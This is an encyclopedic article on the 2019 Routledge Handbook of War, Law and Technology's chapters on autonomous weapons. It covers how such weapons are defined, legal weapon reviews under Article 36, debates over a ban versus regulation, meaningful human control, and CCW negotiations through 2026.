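# The Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology (2019) on autonomous weapons

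## What the handbook is and what its chapters on autonomous weapons assume

The *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology* (2019) is a collection of 30 chapters on new military technology and the law of war. Its subjects include cyber attacks, synthetic biology, outer space and biometrics. About a third of the chapters are relevant to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. James Gow, Rachel Kerr and Guglielmo Verdirame, all of King's College London, edited the book with Ernst Dijxhoorn of Leiden University. Routledge published it on 24 June 2019. The paperback came out in June 2021, and library catalogues sometimes give that year for the chapters.

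### Origin and aim

In her introduction to the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology*, Kerr explains that editors and contributors presented drafts of their chapters at two workshops. The UK Research Councils and Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory, paid for the workshops and for other research behind the book. Tony Gillespie, an engineer who wrote two of the chapters, formerly worked at Dstl. A defence ministry has an interest in how strictly lawyers read the rules on new weapons, but the funders did not impose a single position on the contributors. By Kerr's account, Brian Rappert proposes in chapter 5 to reverse the usual burden of argument, so that those who want a new weapon must make the case for allowing it.

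Kerr says the editors wanted "to stimulate new thinking about these developments" among lawyers, policy specialists and scientists, who seldom work together, rather than to map the legal issues systematically. A reader who wants a statement of the law therefore needs a treatise or a military manual. Kerr asks of the whole field whether new technologies cause new problems or only aggravate old ones. Her introduction often refers to "non-obvious warfare", conflict in which outsiders cannot easily tell who is fighting, how they are fighting or when the fighting began, as in Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014.

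Ten chapters of the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology* bear on autonomous weapons. Five make up the part on autonomy, robotics and drones, three come from the opening part on law and technology, and two come from a later group on future war crimes.

| Chapter | Author and profession | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bill Boothby, lawyer and retired Royal Air Force officer | Weapons law and the legal review of new weapons |
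| 4 | Tony Gillespie, engineer | The same review from a defence technologist's side |
| 5 | Brian Rappert, sociologist of science | Whether law can regulate the humanitarian effects of new technologies |
| 11 | Thrishantha Nanayakkara, roboticist | Autonomy in humans and robots |
| 12 | Jack McDonald, war studies scholar | Autonomous agents and a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes |
| 13 | Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson, law professors | Legal and policy problems of armed drones and autonomous weapon systems |
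| 14 | Maziar Homayounnejad, legal researcher, and Richard Overill, computer scientist | The claim that robots, unlike soldiers, do not rape |
| 15 | Tony Gillespie | Humanity and lethal robots from an engineering perspective |
| 24 | James Gow and Ernst Dijxhoorn, security scholars | Future war crimes involving autonomy and synthetic biology |
| 25 | Homayounnejad, Overill and Gow | Digital evidence for future prosecutions |

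Half of these chapters have an engineer, roboticist or computer scientist among their authors, and Kerr thinks the mix of disciplines sets the book apart from others on the law of armed conflict. One of the engineers, Gillespie, a visiting professor at University College London, has also served as a technical advisor at the United Nations meetings on a possible ban on autonomous weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

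The phrase about selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention comes from the US Defense Department. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, also writes of weapons that "select" and "engage" targets, and adds that they do so by processing sensor data instead of relying on human input.

An armed drone might circle over a stretch of front after its operators have chosen the area, the hour and the kind of target, such as a tank. Software on board compares each image from the drone's camera with the patterns it has learned for tanks. When the match is close enough, the drone dives and explodes, without anyone having chosen that particular tank at that moment.

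Weapons that come close to this description are old. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo with microphones that homed in on German submarines from 1943. Whether Fido fits the American definition depends on what "select" means. An aircrew that dropped it on a submarine they had just watched dive had arguably selected the target themselves, and the torpedo only followed the noise. If they had dropped it into an apparently empty sea to pursue whatever made a sound, the torpedo would have selected the target. Because the hardware is the same in both cases, a definition of this kind classifies uses of a weapon as much as weapons themselves, which makes it hard to ban or approve a piece of equipment as such.

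*Aspiration vs reality*, a report by a UK House of Lords committee, also addresses the problem of definition. It treats autonomy as a spectrum and notes that a weapon may be autonomous in some critical functions but not in others. The committee had been warned in written evidence that a narrow definition would soon go out of date and could hinder international talks. It was not persuaded, because other states and organisations already use flexible definitions that do not depend on a particular technology. It urged the government to adopt working definitions of both "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons.

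Much of the literature instead sorts weapons by a person's role, if any, in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a target and a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, no one supervises the attack or can stop it. These categories do not exactly match the American definition. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands ready to stop it has a human on the loop, but it still counts as autonomous because it needs no further human act to fire. If the missile arrives within seconds, the sailor may have little chance to stop the gun.

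According to Kerr's summary, Boothby assumes that a human is in the loop at the time of writing. Full autonomy is a possible later step, at which point someone would have to establish that the machine can manage the complex decisions involved. Kerr's summary of Gillespie's chapter 4 gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Gillespie examines the growing use of automated decision-support tools in the chain of command and argues that the use of a weapon cannot be separated from the system around it. If so, an officer could approve every attack and still be choosing from a list that software drew up. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" are concerned about this sort of nominal approval.

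### The duties an attacker must meet

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties may fight a war, regardless of who started it. Three of its duties come up constantly in arguments about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, so a machine-gunner who sees a man with a long object on his shoulder has to tell whether it is a rifle or a spade. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. For example, a commander may not flatten an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take beforehand to spare civilians. If an ammunition lorry is about to leave a crowded market for an empty road, a pilot must delay the strike until then if possible.

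These duties make different demands on a machine. Distinction partly requires recognising objects, which software can do well in good conditions. It also requires judging conduct, since a soldier who is trying to surrender may look much like one who is not. Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing civilian damage against military advantage. Kerr, summarising Marco Roscini's chapter on cyber targeting, describes the two as different in nature but equal in standing. Sensors cannot measure military advantage, because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. Precautions fall largely to the people who plan an attack, before any weapon is in the air. Using a weapon that recognises targets well could therefore still be unlawful if the planners sent it to the wrong place or left it there too long.

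### Nanayakkara and the human standard

Discussions of whether a machine could meet these duties tend to judge it against a human soldier. Nanayakkara's chapter 11, *Autonomy of Humans and Robots*, casts doubt on that standard. According to Kerr's introduction, he explains automation technology and how roboticists conceive of autonomy and rationality, and he departs from the "traditional belief that humans are autonomous beings who can take rational decisions".

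Part of the difficulty is that roboticists and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". According to *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, roboticists came to use the word for performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it for the capacity to choose one's own goals, so the two groups cannot debate it straightforwardly. The University of Queensland's law school traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "law" and observes that the philosophical sense sets a very high bar, which even people fail to meet in some circumstances.

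The drone over the front is autonomous in the roboticist's sense, and a soldier who carries out detailed orders step by step is hardly more so. The drone has no autonomy in the philosopher's sense, because people gave it its goals, while the soldier has some, although training, fear, exhaustion and discipline all limit it. The claim that no machine is "really" autonomous may well be right in the philosopher's sense, but it doesn't address the worry about weapons that attack without a further human decision.

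Opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons both rely on comparing them with soldiers. *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (Blog of the APA, 2020) sets out the opponents' argument that compassion and empathy can change what a fighter does, and that a machine removes the only "true moral agent" from the decision. It also grants that people, like machines, decide by probabilities, and that their decisions may be flawed.

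Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, names the roboticist Ronald Arkin as the most prominent advocate of the view that autonomous weapons have humanitarian as well as military merits. It also reports a newer version of the argument from a UN experts' meeting, where several proponents said that autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. A commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) objects that lobbyists and manufacturers seeking new markets are using the struggle against wartime rape for their own ends.

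If Nanayakkara is right about human beings, opponents of autonomous weapons cannot compare the machine with a calm deliberator who weighs civilian lives against military gain, because a frightened nineteen-year-old with two seconds to act mostly falls back on drill. But the claim that a person ought to make the decision to kill does not depend on that person making it well, just as people can defend trial by jury without supposing that juries are always rational. Nanayakkara's challenge therefore weakens the moral objection much less than it weakens the prediction that soldiers will behave better than machines.

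This point helps supporters of autonomous weapons less than one might expect, because people with human failings still write the software and give the orders. In the abstract of chapter 14, *The 'Robots Don't Rape' Controversy*, Homayounnejad and Overill write that engineers could potentially program future humanoid robots with enough manual dexterity to rape and torture. Their historical case is the Bosnian War of 1992–1995, in which an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 women were raped and tortured for the purpose of ethnic cleansing. They call this "strategic rape". When leaders want such crimes as a matter of policy, the individual fighter's self-control is irrelevant, and a machine that never disobeys might serve their purpose. The abstract also cites an experiment in which G. Briggs and M. Scheutz built a robot that rejects human instructions when certain hard-coded conditions are not met,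 so refusal is technically possible if someone chooses to program it.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a 2024 article on military ethics, suggests a sounder comparison, between people who fight with autonomous weapons and people who fight with ordinary ones. It argues that a machine's reliability at a task cannot be compared directly with a human's, because a laboratory score leaves out who uses the weapon and in what setting.

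A machine that identifies fighters more accurately than soldiers do can still harm more civilians if it is used more often. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly identify 2 people in every 100 as fighters, and a machine only 1 in 100. If commanders trust the machine enough to send it into 300 encounters where they would have sent soldiers into 100, it makes three mistakes where the soldiers would have made two. Changes in how commanders act could also reduce harm, for instance if a commander who need not worry about losing a crew lets the weapon hold its fire for longer.

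Another advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't require settling whether soldiers are autonomous or rational. Its practical weakness is that it requires records of how units actually fight with each kind of weapon, which armed forces seldom publish.

### Use by later writers

There is no known review of the handbook, and no confirmed citation of its chapters on autonomous weapons in later work on military AI. The LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), which a research team in Geneva compiled five months after the handbook's publication, does not list it. The compilers do not claim to be complete, but they included two other 2019 edited volumes on the law of armed conflict and a 2014 article by Anderson and Waxman with Daniel Reisner. *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026), an Amsterdam thesis on AI decision-support systems, cites Boothby's 2012 book *The Law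 of Targeting* but not his chapter in the handbook. Scholars of the subject evidently know some of the handbook's contributors through their other work.

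## How a new autonomous weapon is reviewed for legality

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state first studies the weapon and continues through its development, purchase and entry into service. A state buying a weapon cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another government's approval, as Buchan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

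More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapon reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined but review weapons under national policy. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that states outside the protocol still have a legal duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan accepts that argument but finds this duty narrower. It requires a check only before a weapon enters service, and only against the law of armed conflict, whereas Article 36 covers all international law that binds the state, including human rights law. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how thorough they are.

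### The questions a reviewer asks

Reviewers must first decide whether Article 36 covers the item. It applies to weapons and to "means" and "methods" of warfare. Buchan defines a weapon as any instrument people can use to carry out an attack. A means is equipment that does no harm by itself but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that picks out targets for pilots. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones.

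If Article 36 applies, the reviewer checks whether a specific rule bans the weapon. Treaties prohibit blinding laser weapons and chemical weapons, for example. No treaty or customary rule currently prohibits AI systems as such, according to Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). An autonomous weapon system therefore passes this step unless something else about it, such as its warhead, is banned.

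The reviewer then turns to the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause needless suffering, meaning injuries that serve no military purpose. Autonomy seldom matters here, because a bullet causes the same wound whether a person or a computer aimed it. Another rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that no one can aim them at a particular military target or limit their effects. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 is a common example, since its crews could hit London but not a particular barracks there. American military lawyers ask the same three questions, as US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

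For ordinary weapons, the review largely ends there. Whether an attack meets the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions depends on the circumstances, so the law leaves that judgement largely to the commander at the time. An autonomous weapon system changes this division of responsibility because it may choose its target long after the commander has launched it. Vestner and Borgesano therefore want reviewers to examine these duties too whenever a system makes the assessments itself.

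Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer can still approve it with conditions, set out in a checklist that tells commanders when they may deploy it. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so the possibility that someone will ignore the checklist does not make the vehicle unlawful. But this approval is of little use if commanders cannot tell when the vehicle has left the approved conditions, for instance when the weather changes 20 kilometres away.

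### Boothby on necessity and humanity

According to Kerr's introduction to the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology*, Boothby's chapter 3 treats the rules of weapons law as balances that states have struck between military necessity and humanity. The balance for each weapon depends on how much states think they need it and how they interpret the humanitarian objections. To take an example from outside the chapter, Buchan finds no general ban on incendiary weapons but argues that the rule against needless suffering prohibits their use against people and permits it against equipment. On that reading, a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for attacks on structures and empty vehicles.

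If Boothby is right, a reviewer applies a balance that states have already struck, so the outcome cannot depend on how badly an air force needs the weapon or whether the reviewer finds it repugnant. *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace* (2019), an Opinio Juris review of another of his books, quotes him making a similar point, that "existing weapons-law rules" determine whether new weapons are lawful.

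States agreed on most of these rules with human attackers in mind. Boothby's condition for full autonomy is that the machine can manage the complex decisions of an attack, but Article 36 sets no standard for how well it must do so. A reviewer could require the machine to perform as well as a trained soldier, better than one, or only well enough for a setting with few civilians, such as the open sea. Two conscientious states could therefore test the same weapon, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions about its legality.

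### Gillespie on where the weapon ends

Reviewers also need to know what they are testing. In chapter 4, Gillespie claims that the use of a weapon cannot be separated from the system around it, which would widen the review. But according to Kerr's summary, Gillespie also holds that the weapon under review must have clear boundaries, or the review could become open-ended.

A legal review can miss the main danger if its scope is too narrow. Buchan describes an Israeli system called Where's Daddy?, which tracks the army's marked targets to their homes. Officers then decide whether, when and how to attack. A review of the bomb alone would not reveal that the software's purpose is to direct strikes at homes, where relatives and neighbours are likely to be present. Buchan classes the software as a means of warfare, which Article 36 covers even though people take the final decision. In his view,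 the reviewer must warn commanders of the risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and remind them to consider attacking at a later hour or with a smaller munition.

Buchan also offers a test that could serve as Gillespie's boundary. He counts a sensor or piece of software as part of the weapon if it is an "integral element", meaning critical to enabling an attack. He treats all of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon because an unbroken chain runs from spotting an incoming rocket to intercepting it. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the review.

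This test has a weakness in countries such as the United States, which, as Buchan notes, reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. Suppose engineers change an automatic system so that an officer must click to approve each target. Because this step breaks the automatic chain, the targeting software may no longer count as part of the weapon and may escape review, although it works exactly as before. If the officer approves everything within seconds, there is no real human check to replace the lost legal review.

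An engineer would prefer to deal with legal problems before anyone builds the weapon. In *New Technologies and Design for the Laws of Armed Conflict*, Gillespie (2015) argues that engineers can make systems that comply fully with the law if the state plans procurement properly. The law requires attackers to call off a strike when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. For example, a procurement office could turn this duty into a requirement for a radio link that lets an operator stop the weapon up to ten seconds before impact, and engineers could test whether the link works under jamming. Proportionality is harder to turn into a requirement, because no one can specify in advance how much civilian harm would be excessive for every possible military gain. Gillespie returns to the engineer's viewpoint in chapter 15 of the *Routledge Handbook*.

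### An illustration: reviewing the Harpy

The Israeli Harpy, which is not an example from the handbook, can illustrate how Boothby's and Gillespie's questions work together. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter, and then dives into the transmitter. Jaymanne (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, says it can select and engage targets without human intervention. Suppose a state wants to buy a similar weapon that compares each radar signal it receives with a library of stored signals.

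If the reviewer looks only at the aircraft, its sensor and its warhead, the weapon probably passes. No treaty specifically bans anti-radar munitions, and the warhead wounds people as other explosives do. On the test range the munition flies at the radars in its library and ignores the rest, so it is not indiscriminate by nature. Boothby's question about complex decisions also looks easy to answer, since the machine only matches signals.

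The result is less certain once the review covers the library. If one type of surveillance radar serves both air defence batteries and civilian airports, and the library includes it, the munition may destroy an airport's radar while working as its makers intended. No test of the sensor would reveal the problem. The reviewer would have to find out who adds entries to the library, what evidence they need and what they do about radars with civilian users. She might approve the weapon only if its library is limited to radars that guide missiles.

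A radar signal carries no information about the people near the transmitter, so the munition cannot distinguish a battery in the desert from one beside a block of flats. Mission planners therefore have to account for the difference when they choose the search area and the hour. The underlying problem, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), is that the user of an autonomous weapon system does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The report recommends limits on the type of target, the area and the duration. A Harpy that searches for hours needs such limits because the enemy may move a radar into a village after the planners have checked the area. A reviewer who covers mission planning as well as the munition can set a maximum search time, exclude towns and require recent surveillance, rather than leave these decisions to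 each commander.

There is a good argument for the wider review. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection in military doctrine as a process of many stages that narrows a pool of candidates. For the Harpy, the people who compile the library and draw the search area do most of the narrowing, and the munition only completes it. But the library depends on intercepted signals, allies' databases and the software that sorts them, and a reviewer who examined every source would end up in the endless review that Gillespie warns against. Buchan's test suggests stopping at the library, which is integral to the weapon because the weapon cannot choose a target without it, while the intelligence databases behind it are not integral. The planning software could undergo its own review as a means of warfare, at least in states that review such means.

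### Rappert's reversed burden

Every step so far presumes that a state may have a weapon unless a rule forbids it. Rappert's chapter 5 challenges this presumption by reversing the burden of argument. According to Kerr's summary, Rappert observes that past debates fitted humanitarian worries into the balance between military necessity and humanity, and left critics to argue new technologies "out".

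Besides showing that no rule prohibits the Harpy, its buyer would have to explain why it needs a munition that searches on its own when a pilot could fire a missile at a radar she has already located, and why this advantage justifies the added risk to civilians. A standard weapon review does not cover these questions. According to Buchan, Article 36 requires no ethical, policy or economic assessment. Some lawyers would bring ethics in through the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". They read it as a separate standard that every weapon must meet. Buchan rejects this reading because he finds no support for it in what states do, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

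On the narrower question of legality, Buchan's position partly resembles Rappert's, because doubt about how an AI weapon will behave counts against it. Buchan says technical experts bear a significant burden to satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it altogether. Rappert's proposal would extend the burden to also cover whether anyone should have the weapon.

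Someone who puts more weight on military necessity would probably reply that states already took humanity into account when they wrote the rules, so a further presumption against new weapons counts the same concern twice. The presumption would also bind careful states while their enemies ignored it, and it could keep an older, less accurate weapon in service while officials argued over its replacement. McKee and Colclough, who do not discuss Rappert, warn in an article for the Lieber Institute that slow reviews could leave troops unable to keep pace with an enemy who constantly changes tactics, as both sides do in Ukraine.

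This reply is strongest for urgent changes to weapons that a state already uses, where a delay of weeks could lead to soldiers' deaths. It is weaker for new kinds of weapons introduced in peacetime, because development takes years and officials have time to explain why they want them. The concern about older weapons does not defeat Rappert's proposal either, since supporters of a new weapon could cite its greater accuracy as a reason to allow it.

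### Weapons that change after approval

A weapon review normally takes place at a fixed point and assumes that the weapon won't change afterward. Goussac and Liivoja explain that this assumption fails for military AI because developers update and retrain their systems over years of use, and sometimes supply them as a service rather than a finished product. Established test methods also work less well, because a system may be opaque or may fail when conditions differ from its training data. The state still has the legal duty to review the weapon, but private companies hold much of the information a reviewer needs and may treat it as a trade secret.

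Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, so lawyers have to decide when an update makes an old weapon new. Buchan argues that only a material change does. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into enemy networks, but a drone does not need one if it is only given a lighter airframe to save fuel. Vestner and Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, propose a similar line for AI. They borrow it from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which separates "significant" changes from "minor" ones that do not alter a tool's operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano admit that the boundary is hard to draw.

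McKee and Colclough report a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks. The weapon needs new software, perhaps within hours. But a system that has learned to accept tyres as a feature of tanks might also attack a farm lorry carrying tyres. The update could therefore endanger civilians in a new way, even though it may seem minor because the weapon's intended targets are still tanks.

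Under US Army rules, a weapon's original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. A central office of military lawyers must then review the weapon again, and McKee and Colclough believe this office cannot keep up. They suggest that lawyers in combat units could write preliminary reviews, that regional commands could approve changes to systems headquarters has already reviewed, and that a central board could use AI to sort urgent cases. Buchan cautions that commanders and their legal advisers in the field may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, and may have no experts to consult. Regional approval seems the safest suggestion, provided headquarters specifies in advance which tests every update must pass. In the tyre example, the tests could include pictures of loaded lorries.

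Systems that keep learning in the field are harder to review, because there is no update for a lawyer to approve. Many small, immaterial changes could add up to a weapon that behaves very differently from the one that passed review. Australia's official guide, which Buchan cites, extends reviews of autonomous weapon systems across their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan does not think that Article 36 requires continuous review. Even on his view, someone has to monitor a learning weapon to notice a material change, and has to compare it with the version that the reviewer approved, because a comparison with a recent version would miss gradual drift.

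Even with better procedures, a review could not settle how much human involvement the law should require, or which uses of military AI states should jointly rule out. Goussac and Liivoja call weapon reviews "essential but insufficient", partly because a reviewer can only apply existing law.

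## Regulation, a ban and meaningful human control

States must decide for themselves whether to write new law for autonomous weapon systems or ban them outright. Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson, who wrote chapter 13 of the *Routledge Handbook*, have publicly opposed a ban since 2013 and give their reasons in two other works. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), written with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, argues that existing law can accommodate these weapons. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017) compares the US Defense Department's approach with the campaign for a ban.

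### Waxman and Anderson's case for regulation

Both works start from the claim that weapons become autonomous in small steps. A weapon may start with a human in the loop and later have a human only on the loop. A still later version may ask permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. Armed forces take these steps mainly because the faster side tends to win an engagement. Speed can also protect civilians, since less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. In Libya in 2011, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit vehicles moving through a city full of civilians, so the allies asked the United States for surveillance drones and then armed ones. Anderson and colleagues expect similar problems to increase demand for automation.

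If autonomy develops this way, it is not obvious which weapons a ban should cover. Weapons with and without a human override can share the same hardware, and a programmer can remove the override. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know how a unit staffs the weapon, trains its operators and supervises them in combat. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a ban would be easy to evade and hard to enforce. States that refused to join would gain a military advantage, and those that complied would give up weapons that might be more accurate than soldiers.

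They also deny that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum. Anderson and Waxman complain that many observers believe in such a vacuum, although the law of armed conflict governs all weapons, most of which have no treaty of their own.

Anderson and colleagues do want new rules, and propose to develop them at three levels at once:

- **International.** States would eventually agree on an instrument confirming that existing law applies and that weapon reviews are compulsory. It could list what commanders must know before they deploy an autonomous weapon, and set design standards such as a "kill switch" or a minimum quality of sensors. It might be a treaty, or a manual that experts write and states endorse.
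- **National.** Each state would issue its own rules on the same matters. It could keep the details secret but should publish its general policy, as the United States did in 2012.
- **Industry and armed forces.** Manufacturers would get clear guidance on what not to build. Militaries would write operating procedures and rules of engagement, and the two would devise tests together.

The Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology recommends that states share information informally and let their practices converge before anyone drafts a treaty, because formal negotiations that start too early "tend to lock states into rigid political positions".

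One of their arguments against a ban also counts against this proposal. They say a programmer can remove a human override unnoticed, and a compulsory kill switch is a human override. If outsiders cannot verify a ban, they cannot verify this standard either. The proposal still has an advantage over a ban, because a state gains less by cheating on a rule that lets it keep the weapon.

### The case for a ban

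In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The report became the manifesto of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition modelled on the campaign against anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, instead proposed that states suspend testing, production and use until they had agreed on a legal framework. Anderson and colleagues see similar caution in a 2012 article by Rappert and others, who favoured measures such as "initially limiting use".

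Supporters of a ban argue that machines cannot make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require. The military advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, can vanish within the hour if the enemy crosses it. *Losing Humanity* holds that autonomous weapons will never comply with the law, however advanced AI becomes.

Anderson and Waxman answer that nobody can know this about technology far in the future. The 2014 article adds that the difficulty depends on the setting. An aircraft fighting other aircraft over the open ocean puts few civilians at risk, and in many other cases a commander can make the legal judgement before launch. Military lawyers doubt that soldiers apply proportionality well.

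This reply is a good argument against a total ban, which would also cover the weapon over the ocean. It is much weaker for weapons used in cities. Anderson and colleagues themselves expect technical improvements to bring autonomous weapons into places where civilians live, and a commander's judgement goes out of date there while the weapon searches. They also concede that proportionality has no accepted formula. Without one, a state would struggle to show that its machine applies the rule correctly.

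A moral objection would remain even if machines made no mistakes. On this view, killing is tolerable in war only if someone who understands what it means to take a life decides to do it. A machine that matches a person's image to a profile lacks that understanding, and being killed by it offends human dignity. *Losing Humanity* also relies on the argument from soldiers' compassion.

Anderson and colleagues respond that the law of armed conflict exists largely to restrain other emotions, such as fear, anger and vengeance. They cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wrote in 2011 that soldiers' record of obeying the law is "far from perfect". But this argument is about results, and the dignity objection does not depend on them. Their comparison with artillery and long-range missiles, which also kill people whom no one on the firing side has seen, is a better answer. Opponents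 must then explain why a gunner who shells a trench respects the dignity of the soldiers in it, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon there does not. They can say that the gunner at least chose that trench. That distinction has some force against a weapon that roams for hours, but very little against one that searches a single field for ten minutes.

Accountability is the remaining objection. If an autonomous weapon kills a family in a car, the programmer may not have intended it, the commander may not have foreseen it, and no court can punish a machine. Anderson and colleagues reply that the commander is responsible for an operation, including the choice of weapons. But the law judges commanders on the information they had at the time, so one who launched a well-tested weapon in good faith may not be guilty of any crime. Anderson and colleagues also accept that people may be unable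 to predict what such a system will do or to reconstruct afterwards why it did it. They therefore identify who should answer for the attack, but do not show that a court could convict anyone.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. That November it sent a memorandum to delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Anderson and colleagues record that the idea had become a major theme by the CCW's meeting in May 2014.

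The phrase "meaningful human control" moves the argument from the machine's autonomy, which had no generally accepted definition, to the person's part in the attack. It is also vague enough to suit governments with opposing aims. A state that favours a ban can take it to mean that a person must choose every target, while a state developing autonomous weapons can say that it already exercises meaningful control by testing the weapon, limiting the search area and leaving the launch to an officer.

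The United States has preferred to speak of human judgement rather than control. Its Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in the same month as *Losing Humanity*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control suggests the ability to affect the attack as it unfolds. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, and Anderson and Waxman observe that it treats even full autonomy as a legitimate design aim in some circumstances. The department kept the wording on human judgement when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

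In practice, control depends on what the operator knows and how much time she has. Suppose software shows an officer a shape it has labelled a tank. To have meaningful control over the attack, she needs to see what surrounds the target, know what the software tends to mistake for tanks, and be free to refuse. If the software proposes 30 targets an hour, she has two minutes for each. At 300 an hour, she has 12 seconds, and she has little control over the attack even though she still presses the button.

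Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini tried to make the idea precise in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They assign the human three roles, which are to prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, to be someone a court could hold responsible, and to be the moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives. These roles correspond closely to the three objections behind the call for a ban. Since no single level of control suits every weapon, they make the strictest levels the default and allow looser control only for exceptions that states have agreed on and listed. A ship's anti-missile gun would be a natural candidate for an exception, because it has only seconds to fire and its targets are not people.

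This scheme is much clearer than the phrase "meaningful human control" alone, because it specifies what a state should do when it is unsure how a weapon will behave. But states would have to agree internationally on a list of exceptions, which they may not manage if they cannot agree on a treaty. The scheme would also be hard to enforce, since a weapon that requires approval in peacetime exercises may need only a software change to operate without it.

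According to Kerr, the *Routledge Handbook* addresses the substance of meaningful human control, though not necessarily under that name, when Gillespie looks beyond the individual weapon to the system around it. His concern has since become more pressing. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, another component validates it and a third attacks, with roles changing as circumstances do. It may be unclear in advance who controls a weapon in such a network, yet most proposals for meaningful human control assume an identifiable operator.

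### The CCW and the General Assembly in 2026

In 2023 the CCW's member states told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let states work on a text without deciding whether it would become binding law. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

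The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This partly answers a complaint in the 2014 article that a ban on "lethal decision making" would leave unclear whether a machine may attack a tank with a crew inside. The new wording depends on whether people die, so it seems to cover such an attack.

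Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that they operate together. Sari warns in a post for EJIL: Talk! that the new wording could cover components that are merely capable of contributing to an attack, and perhaps subject them to weapon reviews. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

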